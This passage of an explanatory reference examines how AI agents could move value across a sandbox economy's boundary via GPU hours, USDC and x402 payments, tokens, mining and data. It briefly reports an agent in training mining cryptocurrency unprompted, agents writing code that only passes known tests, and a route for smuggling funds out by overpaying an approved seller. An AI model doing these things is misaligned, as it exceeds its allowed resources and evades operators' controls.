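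Li and colleagues argue that these units measure a chip's rated performance rather than the performance a customer receives. Their alternative starts from five properties of the hardware, then adjusts for the network, heat, faults and how busy the machine is. They compared two ways of rating chips, one calibrated on real work and one based on manufacturers' specifications. The ratings for AMD's MI300X differed by 74%, and those for Huawei's Ascend 910B differed by 31% in the opposite direction. If gaps this large are real, a buyer who trusted a fixed conversion table could seriously overpay. However, they say that nobody can reproduce the calibrated figures from the specifications, so outsiders would need their test data to tell which rating was right.

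They also checked the system's bills at a site in Shanghai. The site's ten servers had a combined capacity of 59.5 units, so at 78% utilisation over a 720-hour month they should have supplied about 33,400 unit-hours. The system billed 33,000. This suggests it did not charge for more computing than the machines could provide, but it doesn't show that customers got useful work from every unit. The developers also ran the test on their own network.

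Li and colleagues combine metering with spot checks to make exaggeration unprofitable for sellers on average. In a simplified version, if a false claim earns $100 when unchecked and costs $2,000 in penalties when checked, the seller loses money on average once the chance of a check exceeds about 4.8%. A sandbox operator could enforce such a rule by holding a deposit from each seller.

Another approach is to charge for what a job consumes. *Agora* (2025) proposes this for GPUs. Of the ten providers whose billing it surveyed, several already metered GPU, CPU and memory use separately, by the second. Charging for consumption would reduce disputes over slow machines, because a job waiting for the network would use less of the chip and the customer would pay less.

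Xing proposes standardizing model output instead of hardware. A "standard inference token" would come from any model that reaches set scores on three tests, based on GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. Traders would settle futures against an average of providers' prices, adjusted for each model's capability. In simulations, hedging with these futures reduced the volatility of a company's costs by 62% to 78%.

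Those simulations assume that token prices jump upwards about three times a year and that futures closely follow customers' costs, so they don't show how well real contracts would work. The quality standard is also low. Models far better than GPT-4 Turbo are now common, and a buyer who needs one would get little protection from futures on tokens that a much cheaper model could supply. A committee could raise the required scores regularly, but tokens under the old and new standards would then be different products.

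### A range for k

The retention factor for a GPU hour depends mostly on when the hour begins. The exponential term in the formula for k suits gradual losses, but not a booking that expires at a set time. If a reservation is already running and has N days left, waiting T days loses T/N of the remaining hours.

The next table assumes the 12% AWS fee, the 25% annual decline in rents from *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework*, a 5% loss from machines that perform worse than advertised, and a ten-day wait at the sandbox boundary. The last two figures are this reference's own assumptions.

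| What crosses | k |
|---|---|
| Reservation that starts after the wait | 0.83 |
| Reservation with a year left | 0.81 |
| Reservation with 90 days left | 0.74 |
| Reservation with 30 days left | 0.55 |
| Booking for one of the next ten days | 0 |

For transferable reservations of three months or more, a reasonable range for k is 0.7 to 0.9. The top of the range would require a fee of about 5%, good testing and a wait of only a few days. Renting on demand outside the sandbox for immediate use inside it should have a k of 0.95 to 1, since the main cost is the payment fee. If the provider or the operator forbids transfers out, k for export by sale is zero, although an agent might still use the hours to make something it can export, such as software or newly mined coins.

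These estimates compare an hour's resale price with the market price of similar hours. Someone who paid AWS or Azure $10 for an on-demand H100 hour will probably not recover that from buyers who can rent one elsewhere for $2 to $3.50, even if the transfer is free. If compute is priced in another crossing asset that costs almost nothing to move, and a reservation has a k of 0.8, the inside price of compute can fall 20% below the outside price or rise 25% above it before arbitrage becomes profitable.

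## Stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value in an ordinary currency, usually one US dollar. Its issuer supports that value by holding reserves and redeeming coins for dollars. Stablecoins avoid two problems with GPU reservations, which lose hours while the seller waits at the sandbox boundary and can be hard for a buyer to value. Agents mostly use USDC, which the American company Circle issues. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* put the amount of USDC in circulation at $73.3 billion in September 2026.

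Any agent that controls a wallet can receive USDC, without a bank account or a contract with Circle. The blockchain records every transfer, so the agent can check within seconds that the coins are genuine and have arrived. Holding them costs only the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere. At 4% a year, the lost interest over a ten-day review is about 0.11% of the coins' value. A GPU reservation with 30 days left would lose a third of its hours over the same period.

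Coinbase, a crypto exchange, receives part of the income from USDC's reserves under a contract with Circle. BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?* reports that Coinbase earned about $307 million from stablecoins in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a quarter of its net revenue. Coinbase therefore earns more when agents hold USDC, and it also developed the protocol that most agents use to spend it.

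### One payment under x402

That protocol, x402, makes a payment part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. It is named after the status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the web's engineers reserved the code in 1997 for online payments, but these never became routine because fixed card fees made small payments uneconomic.

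Coinbase's *How it works* lists the steps. Suppose an agent wants a forecast from a weather service that charges one cent, an example from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026):

1. **Request.** The agent asks the service's server for the forecast.
2. **Price quote.** The server replies with code 402, a price of 0.01 USDC, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. **Signed payment.** The agent signs an authorisation with its wallet's secret key and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for sellers, checks the signature, and the server then prepares the forecast.
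4. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves 0.01 USDC from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
5. **Delivery.** The server sends the forecast and confirms the payment.

Coinbase's *FAQ* gives a settlement time of about one second. Sellers can wait for more confirmations from the blockchain before delivering, which is safer but slower. Nobody can reverse a standard payment, so the seller has to send a new payment to give a refund. The ledger shows only that the money moved, so the agent still has to judge whether the forecast is any good. *Five Attacks* describes one way a buyer can pay and receive no service.

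Coinbase's own facilitator charges $0.001 per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month, which are free (*CDP Facilitator*). The table compares this with a standard American online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the example used in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026).

| Payment | Coinbase's fee as a share | Card fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 10% | about 3,000% |
| $0.04 | 2.5% | about 750% |
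| $1 | 0.1% | 33% |
| $100 | 0.001% | 3.2% |

A 10% fee on a one-cent purchase is still high. Sellers can reduce it by batching payments, in which case the facilitator checks signed vouchers for free and settles thousands of them in one transaction. Batching 1,000 one-cent payments cuts the fee to 0.01% of their value. Card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle.

The low fee depends on the network and on a subsidy. Coinbase's *Facilitator* explains that the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee, called gas, although the *FAQ* lists gas as a separate cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the total gas bill for 136.7 million payments on Base, which work out at about 0.10 and 0.26 cents per payment. Coinbase's charge of 0.1 cents would therefore at best just cover the gas. *A402* (2026) calculates that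 100 x402 requests on Ethereum's main network would cost about $95, or 95 cents each.

### How much agents pay

According to BTC-ECHO, the tracking site x402scan had counted almost 236 million x402 transactions, worth about $56.5 million, by early November 2026. Only about three million of them took place in the previous 30 days.

These totals include a lot of activity that isn't trade. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer on the ledger. The record doesn't show whether an agent or a simple script made the payment, or whether the same person owns both wallets.

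Ling and colleagues tried to separate real purchases from the rest by following the money. They studied Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, and for each large recipient they traced who had funded the wallets that paid it and where it sent its receipts. They then sorted the payments into three groups:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet pays itself, or money circulates in a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
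| Between wallets in one linked group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

One funder, for example, gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. This cost the funder about $6,900. Three other wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of one another.

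Public rankings of x402 services count completed transactions, so services have a reason to inflate their counts, and facilitators have been paying most of the cost. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments dropped by about 684,000. Several of the big groups were winding down at about the same time, so the fee may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that the small transaction taxes Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets could discourage fake trade while barely affecting an arbitrageur who moves $100 at a time.

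Ling and colleagues do not accuse the operators of fraud, because a platform that holds money for many users could produce similar transfers when it settles its internal accounts. They therefore put independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million total. The lower figure includes only payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no detected link to them. The upper figure includes every payment that was not provably fictitious. It is generous because it includes all the payments inside linked groups that weren't fully closed.

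Hodge (2026) used different tests in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the analytics company TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million. Hodge then looked for payers that behaved like agents, for instance by paying varying amounts. The stricter of two versions of this test also required months of activity. Depending on the version, 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value passed, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day would fail.

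After also removing wash trading (trades between accounts with the same owner) and test payments, Visa and the data company Artemis arrived at an adjusted x402 volume of $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later version of their figure, with about 90% of adjusted spending coming from roughly 4,000 wallets.

| Estimate | Period | Total value | Value after screening |
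|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | higher than the screened figure | $15.0 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks agentic |
| x402scan | May 2025 to early November 2026 | $56.5 million | no screening |

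The screened figures differ partly because they measure different things, but some of the raw counts conflict. iProUP, citing the data company Token Terminal, reported 66.3 million agent payments in 90 days. However, Ling and colleagues' total for Base and Solana in June and Hodge's total for September differ by only about 13 million payments.

More than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less, according to a Chainalysis analysis cited in wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The article credits all 138 million of the payments to AI agents, but no one can confirm that from the ledger. Chainalysis also found a sign that people now set up wallets specifically for x402 payments. In late 2025 the median wallet made its first x402 payment 73 days after first receiving funds, and by the third quarter of 2026 the wait was 18 minutes.

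Agents that shop for people mostly pay in other ways. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases in 2026, about 25 times the unscreened x402 total. Neither amount could noticeably move the price of USDC, which has $73 billion in circulation. If a sandbox used USDC, its currency's value would therefore be set outside the sandbox.

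### Costs that remain

Converting USDC into dollars in a bank account takes more than a transfer between wallets. Circle redeems coins for business customers that have passed its identity checks, and most other holders sell theirs through an exchange with its own checks. An agent can't pass these checks by itself, so its owner needs an account. An owner who already has one usually loses little in the conversion, but for an owner refused by every exchange, k for reaching bank money may be close to zero even though the coins still work as money on the blockchain.

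The services that make x402 easy to use can also refuse payments. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and Circle screens both parties before its facilitator settles a payment. Agents can avoid these companies by submitting transfers to the blockchain themselves, but they would then need ether for gas.

Everyone who holds USDC depends on Circle, its issuer, which can freeze the coins at any address. In August 2022, after the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC linked to it. The owner of a frozen coin can still prove that it is genuine but can't spend it. If one transfer in a thousand ended in a freeze, the average loss would be 0.1%, similar to the interest a holder gives up in ten days by keeping money in USDC. For an agent that keeps its whole budget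 in one wallet, the small chance of losing everything would matter more than the average loss.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, makes redemption more predictable. It requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of permitted reserves for every dollar of coins, publish clear procedures for timely redemption, disclose their fees in plain language, and give at least seven days' notice before raising them. The statute itself does not define "timely" in hours, and holders with a right to redeem are still subject to identity checks. Issuers must also be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order, and they may not pay holders interest. The law takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

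Redemption matters most when people doubt the reserves. In March 2023, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Banks were closed for the weekend, and USDC fell below 90 cents before recovering when the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Anyone who sold near the low lost more than a tenth of their money, while those who could wait until Monday lost almost nothing.

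Smaller stablecoins and USDC on little-used blockchains have thin markets, so a large seller may have to accept a discount or pay to move the coins to a busier network.

The next table gives this reference's own estimates of k for USDC in normal conditions.

| Crossing | k |
|---|---|
| Transfer of $100 between wallets on Base | above 0.999 |
| Unbatched one-cent x402 payment, after the free allowance | 0.90 |
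| One-cent x402 payment in a batch of 1,000 | above 0.999 |
| Sale for bank money by an owner with a verified account | 0.98 to 1 |

### Volatile coins and tokens for agents

Bitcoin and ether can move between the sandbox and the outside economy almost as easily as USDC. Any wallet on the right network can receive them, and the ledger proves ownership. Their weakness as a store of value is price risk, which k does not include. If a coin typically moves 3% in a day and each day's move is independent, it typically moves 3% × √10, or about 9.5%, over ten days. The coin is as likely to gain as to lose, but a trader who expects to make 5% from a price gap may not accept that risk.

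The risk that a coin's price will change during a transfer almost disappears if the transfer takes a minute. Volatile coins can therefore link prices well across a boundary when transfers are fast, as bitcoin and ether did between Korea and the United States, but poorly when transfers require a long review. An agent can also convert dollars into bitcoin just before a transfer and back just after, if both sides have a busy market.

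Tokens launched by or for agents usually lack such markets. An early example is GOAT, which an anonymous person created in October 2024 and which was promoted by Truth Terminal, an AI-run social media account. Its total value passed $1 billion the following month, but it had lost more than 90% of that by the next spring. x402 later became a way to launch tokens. In October 2025, people began using it to pay for newly created units of the token PING, and Ling and colleagues connect this to a jump of almost 1.5 million payments in a day. They consider the jump a result of token speculation, with little demand for services. Hodge similarly found that much of the payment volume in late 2025 was consistent with the minting of meme tokens, which people buy mainly because they expect others to buy them.

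The public ledger shows which contract issued a token named after an agent, how many units exist and who has transferred them, but not whether the agent works, earns anything or will share its income with holders. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's wallet, but Hodge notes that nobody verifies these declarations and most participants don't make them. DIEM at least gives holders a claim to a daily service that they can test, while a token with no such claim has only resale value.

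Other cryptocurrencies also have a weaker regulatory position than stablecoins. After the Senate failed to advance a broader crypto bill in September 2026, PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Weekly* described stablecoins as crypto's only regulated offering.

Thin trading makes k depend on the size of the sale. Many new tokens trade in a pool that holds both the token and a stablecoin, and a common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Somebody who sells tokens worth V at the current price, into a pool with R dollars of stablecoin, receives

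V / (1 + V/R)

before fees. With $20,000 in the pool, the results are:

| Tokens sold, at the current price | Stablecoins received | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $198 | 0.99 |
| $5,000 | $4,000 | 0.80 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.50 |
| $100,000 | $16,667 | 0.17 |

So an agent holding $100,000 of such a token can turn only a sixth of it into money at once. It could sell slowly, but it would then hold a volatile asset for longer and depend on new buyers arriving. The token can therefore link prices inside and outside the sandbox only for small amounts.

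### Mining turns compute into coins

If a sandbox gives agents GPU hours that they may use but not resell, an agent could still use the hours to mine cryptocurrency and then sell the coins. Mining means running the calculations that some blockchains reward with new coins. This is conversion by use, like writing a program with API credits, but the agent needs no customer for its work. It also solves the storage problem, because the agent can keep the coins after the GPU hours would have expired.

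The agent needs control of a real machine, but API credits and DIEM pay only for a model's answers.

The exchange rate is terrible. The cloud security company Sysdig gave a well-known estimate in its 2022 threat report, which is now history but remains a useful guide to the scale of the loss. It studied TeamTNT, a criminal group that broke into other people's cloud accounts to mine Monero. Sysdig attributed about $8,100 of coins to the group and estimated that the victims' bills came to more than $430,000, or about $53 for each dollar mined. Measured against the cloud bill,

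k = 1 / 53 ≈ 0.019.

The thieves made money because the victims paid for the machines. Without theft, mining at this rate is worthwhile only when compute costs less than 2% as much inside the sandbox as outside, or when the agent would otherwise waste the compute. If a GPU hour costs $2 outside, mining would keep the inside price from falling below about four cents.

Sysdig's ratio depends on what the victims were charged. If the same machines could be rented elsewhere for a third of the price, k at that lower price would be about 0.06. The ratio also changes with coin prices, mining difficulty and the type of machine. Monero is mined on ordinary processors, so the estimate is only a rough guide for GPUs. GPU owners lost their largest source of mining income when Ethereum ended mining in September 2022.

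*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, reports that an agent in training used some of its computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An operator that bans the resale of compute therefore also has to monitor how agents use it. Blocking connections to known mining services would stop the simplest attempts.

### Is a sandbox that settles in stablecoins still separate?

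When agents in a sandbox economy pay one another in the dollar stablecoin USDC, a dollar is worth the same inside the sandbox as outside it. The same would be true if an operator exchanged credits for dollars at a fixed rate. In either case, if an asset can be moved both into and out of the sandbox, its prices inside and outside can differ only because of losses in moving the asset itself.

Financial losses in the sandbox also spread to the outside economy immediately, because using USDC removes the buffer that a separate agent currency would provide. Problems outside can affect the sandbox too. At the low point of that weekend in March 2023, agents that had agreed prices in USDC would have been receiving coins worth less than 90 cents, although nothing in their own market had changed.

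Two places that share a currency can still have different prices. Ecuador has used the US dollar since 2000, yet a haircut costs much less in Quito than in Miami, because customers won't fly to Ecuador for one. Similarly, agents could pay USDC for priority on the sandbox's own servers, and the price of priority could rise tenfold without affecting anyone outside. A sandbox can have its own shortages and slumps in anything that can't be traded across its boundary.

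An operator could also give each agent a wallet that pays only approved addresses, with a daily limit and a delay on withdrawals. The coins would then be hard to take out of the sandbox, however easily they circulate elsewhere. But they could still leave through any approved seller who also has an outside wallet. An agent could overpay such a seller for a trivial service and have the seller send the difference to the agent's owner.

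The x402 data are inconclusive. Four of the groups that Ling and colleagues studied moved about $779,000 in USDC internally and sent none of it outside, so stablecoins can circulate in a closed loop. However, nothing prevented the money from leaving, and whoever ran those wallets seems to have had no reason to send it elsewhere. The wider network doesn't look much like an economy of agents trading with one another. Money flows from payers to sellers and rarely back, and the 40 largest recipients have almost no customers in common.

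A sandbox that uses stablecoins can remain separate from the outside economy, but its currency no longer helps separate it. The operator has to rely on controlling the wallets and limiting which goods can leave. Those limits are hardest to enforce on goods that agents can make themselves and send out as files.

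## Datasets and code

An agent that sells a dataset or program as a file keeps its own copy. Economists call such goods non-rival, because the seller can supply another buyer without giving anything up. GPU hours and stablecoins are different, because the seller no longer has them after the sale.

Exporting GPU hours from a sandbox raises their price inside it and lowers their price outside. Exporting copies of a file leaves just as many copies inside, so the outside price falls but the inside price may not rise.

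### One-sided arbitrage

Suppose the operator exchanges credits at 10 to the dollar and crossing the boundary costs nothing. A GPU hour and a copy of a program both cost 20 credits ($2) inside, and both sell for $6 outside. As traders export GPU hours, agents inside compete for the ones that remain. The price might rise inside and fall outside until both reach $4, when the exports stop. How the program's price changes depends on who may copy it.

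| What traders export | Final price inside | Final price outside |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | $4 | $4 |
| Program, if traders must buy a new copy from the author for each sale | $2 | $2 |
| Program, if anyone with a copy may sell more | about 1 cent | about 1 cent |
| Program, if only the author may sell copies | $2 | $6 |

With free copying, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of sending a file (one cent in the table). Cheap copies can then come back into the sandbox and lower the price there too, so the two prices meet far below where either started.

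If traders have to buy every copy from the author, the author may notice the resale and choose to charge more inside the sandbox, though no shortage forces the price up. If only the author can sell, the $4 gap can last indefinitely. A licence can restrict sales in this way, and so can secrecy, for instance if the author keeps the program on a private server and sells only its results. The protections that keep a file's outside price high therefore also stop traders from closing the gap.

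Free copying hurts whoever paid to make the file. If a program costs $300 to write, the author needs to sell 50 copies at $6 each, or 30,000 at one cent each, to recover the money.

Limits on volume are much less useful for datasets and code than for compute, because a single copy can supply every buyer outside the sandbox. A cap of 100 GPU hours a day restricts how much compute leaves, but a cap of one file a day hardly matters for any particular program.

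### What datasets cost outside

Data has prices outside the sandbox, but an agent would often have trouble finding them. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected listings for 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces, including those run by Amazon's cloud business and by Snowflake, a data-storage company.

| How the seller charges | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 6,706 | 42% |
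| Price by negotiation | 4,510 | 28% |
| Subscription | 2,854 | 18% |
| One-off payment | 1,450 | 9% |
| Payment for each use | 627 | 4% |

Fewer than a third of the products have a published price above zero. The Zhejiang exchange in China shows a price for 99% of its products, while the Shanghai exchange leaves the prices of all 447 of its products to negotiation. If agents may import free products, sellers inside the sandbox can't charge much for similar data.

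Sun and colleagues explain why sellers find data hard to price. Making another copy costs almost nothing, so sellers can't base the price on that cost, and the same records can earn very different amounts for different buyers. Sellers are left to compare similar products, which is difficult when marketplaces use different categories and many sellers hide their prices.

The best-known recent figure comes from a lawsuit against Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that about $1.38 billion remains after legal fees and other costs, or $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed works. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits this equally with the publisher. Several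 people and law firms filed appeals in August, which could delay the payments.

The $3,127 is compensation for past piracy, not the price of a licence to train on a book. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) notes that an earlier judge in the case had found such training lawful and faulted Anthropic only for how it acquired the books. Licensing deals are closer to a market price. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 per title for three years of use in AI training, with half going to the author. That year, Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit posts.

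An agent with only a copy of a book can't charge either price, because buyers pay those prices for permission to use the book. An unauthorised copy could even have negative value, since the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement are $150,000 per work, according to Writer Beware. A careful buyer would therefore want proof that the seller has the right to sell. It is also unclear whether API resellers have the right to sell the logs they may be selling as training data.

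### Arrow's information problem

Checking the contents is even harder. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the sale of information as a game between a buyer and a seller. If the seller hides the information until the buyer pays, owners of the best information leave and the market can collapse, as in the "market for lemons" that threatens resold API access. If the seller shows the information first, only the law or a trusted third party can make the buyer pay.

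A confidentiality agreement is only a partial remedy, because the seller has to discover the misuse, prove it and go to court. Free samples are another, but Sun and colleagues could download public samples for only 255 of the 16,147 products they studied, all from one marketplace.

### Agents that inspect and forget

A person who has read a document can't choose to forget it, but a program's memory can be wiped. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace on this idea:

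1. A buyer's agent posts a question and the most it may spend.
2. Sellers' agents search their documents and send offers. Each offer contains the full text of a passage and a price.
3. Software picks the three most relevant offers. The language model behind the buyer's agent reads them and decides which to buy.
4. The marketplace pays the sellers and erases every rejected passage from the agent's memory.

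The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. A language model wrote each of the 110 questions from a particular passage, so Rahaman and colleagues knew which passage held the answer. They compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the titles of the papers and sections.

With inspection, agents bought only the right passage 18.34% more often when running on Llama 2, 17.24% more often on GPT-4 and 4.79% more often on GPT-3.5. Inspection also improved the final answers. Without it, answers stopped improving after an agent spent about $50 in play money, while agents that could inspect kept improving.

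The order of the offers affected what these agents bought, and GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless instructed to argue both sides first. The agents ran on 2023 models, and current ones would probably do better. Sellers in the simulation also couldn't change their prices, so it can't show how inspection affects market prices.

The forgetting is the larger weakness. It worked because the marketplace ran the buyers' agents and controlled their memory, whereas an agent on its owner's computer could save everything it read. A sandbox operator could insist on running the agents that inspect goods, but this would help with exports only if outside buyers accepted it too.

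Inspection is also better at showing whether information is relevant than whether it is true. A model can see that a table contains the addresses of dentists in Ohio, but not that a third of them have moved. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a protocol that lets the inspecting model buy more information from the market, such as another agent's check of the data, before deciding whether to buy the data itself. Software for running such a market already exists. Every extra check costs money, so the method suits expensive datasets best.

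### Inspection in secure hardware

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller each send an agent into one. The seller's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain. The hardware releases the information and the payment together if they agree, and deletes the whole session if they don't.

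The model is theoretical, with no experiment. Suppose a dataset is worth $100,000 to the buyer, and the seller could make $40,000 from it without selling it. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and no sale takes place. With protection, the agents split the $60,000 gain equally, so the price is $70,000.

Real hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers. Thieves would then need m providers to conspire. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, the most valuable secret that is safe to reveal is

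Φ = m × C × (1 − (1 − p)^m) / (1 − p)^m

With a penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth up to about $111,000, and three can protect a secret worth up to about $1.1 million. If the secret is worth more, the seller should reveal only part of it.

The formula assumes that catching any one conspirator is enough to punish them all. But under the inequality just before it in the paper, they are punished only if every one of them is caught. Three providers would then protect only about $3,000, so the amount protected depends heavily on how a court or a contract assigns blame.

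The agents can make some pricing errors before the buyer expects to lose money. In one example, where the seller gets 60% of the value, a cap on the buyer's budget allows random errors to be 50% larger before that happens. Stephenson and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for complicated inventions, and that attackers have found ways to get data out of secure hardware.

The scheme also needs the seller's agent to recognise when it is safe to talk. A language model can't detect what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on what it reads. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to sell ten inventions and varied the evidence that the conversation was secure. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). They ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs.

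| Evidence given to the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| An unsupported claim that it is | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and a security check that passes | 0.468 |
| The same claim, and a security check that fails | 0.091 |

In theory, agents in a secure environment should reveal everything, but even when the check passed they revealed less than half on average, with large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the check passed, while GPT-4o's fell sharply. All ten models revealed less when the check failed.

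The bare claim raised average disclosure by almost half, which is more worrying for a seller because a dishonest marketplace could get secrets out of some agents just by calling itself secure. None of the runs used real secure hardware, and Bottazzi and Park had to assume that an agent reveals more because it feels safer. Their results still give reason to doubt that agents would use such a system as the theory predicts.

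### Stale data and limits on resale

A dataset can lose its value as its facts go out of date, even if the file stays intact. Tomašev and colleagues imagine an agent that sells robots a summary of where other robots are, so that they can decide which jobs to accept. That summary might be useless within minutes. A list of business contacts stays useful for longer. If it loses half its value in a year, it would lose about 2% during a ten-day review at the sandbox boundary. A data feed that loses half its value in a day would have about 0.1% of its value left after the same review.

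According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), AI models are running out of new public data, and some AI laboratories pay a lot for fresh, high-quality data. The survey adds that the leading laboratories have not confirmed buying from data brokers, which are companies that gather data from many sources and sell it.

Frequent updates give data sellers some protection from copying, because someone who copies today's file still needs tomorrow's. This may be one reason subscriptions are the most common type of paid product in Sun and colleagues' collection.

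Dataset licences commonly let customers use data in their own business but not pass it on. An agent that buys a dataset under such a licence inside a sandbox can't lawfully resell it outside, even if the price there is much higher. It could still sell a market report based on the data, if the licence allows it.

Dataset prices can affect one another even when resale is banned, because buyers can choose where to buy. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) gives an example in which an advertiser wants a complete list of target customers. The full list costs $3,000, but the male and female halves cost $1,000 each, so the advertiser saves $1,000 by buying the halves separately. A buyer with access to both sides of the sandbox boundary could buy each half wherever it was cheaper, so sellers would have to watch prices on the other side.

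### What tests can and cannot check in code

Buyers can check code more cheaply than most data because they can run it. A typical test gives the program an input with a known answer and checks whether the output matches. Once somebody has written the tests, running a thousand of them may cost less than a cent.

Tests also get around part of Arrow's problem. The seller can keep the program on a server and return only the results for inputs the buyer sends. The buyer sees that the program works without getting a copy, though a buyer who sends enough inputs may learn to imitate it.

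Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A program can pass every test and still be insecure, slow or hard to change, or contain code that the seller had no right to copy. An agent that knows the tests in advance may also write a program that handles those cases and little else.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, show that simple tests can overstate the value of a model's work. They turned freelance job adverts into 1,115 small programming tasks, gave each an estimated price and checked the answers with no more than four tests per task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model even then, "earned" $1.52 million of the roughly $1.6 million available. The tasks were much simpler than the advertised jobs, so a real client who paid by the same tests would have received much less than the original adverts asked for.

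Outside buyers have AI agents too, which further limits what code can sell for. A buyer won't pay $50 for a program that their own agent could write for $5 of inference. The agents that beat Minecraft in October 2026 wrote their programs for about 19 cents each. As models improve, the price of ordinary code should depend more and more on the price of inference, even if no inference can cross the boundary. The price of data about the world depends less on the price of inference, since a model can't work out this morning's warehouse stock from reasoning alone.

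### What agents could earn from outside work

In early 2025, OpenAI measured what models could earn by writing code for real clients. Its SWE-Lancer benchmark used more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid people a total of $1 million. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some, the model acted as a manager and chose between competing proposals.

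The best model completed about 26% of the coding jobs and 45% of the management jobs. Noever and McKee value this work at roughly $400,000. Nobody paid the models, so the figure is the value of the work at human prices.

The latest comparable score is far higher but less well documented. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Digital Applied, a marketing blog, repeats a table from that launch in which the model scored 81.4% on a subset of SWE-Lancer's coding jobs, up from 76.0% for the previous version. The result is OpenAI's own and is reported here secondhand. The jobs were also a year old by then, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

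Independent results exist for a broader mix of freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test based on 240 projects by Upwork freelancers, priced at a median of $200 and an average of $633. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on this test rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year.

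Most of these projects involve design, video, audio or architecture, with some data analysis and web applications, so they are a poor guide to code alone. They allow a rough estimate of how much value an agent keeps when it uses inference to produce work for sale outside the sandbox. The next table multiplies each model's success rate by the price of a project and divides the result by the testers' spending limit per project.

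| Model | Accepted projects | Spending limit | Income per dollar spent, at the average price | At the median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $0.67 | $0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $1.05 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $0.79 | $0.25 |

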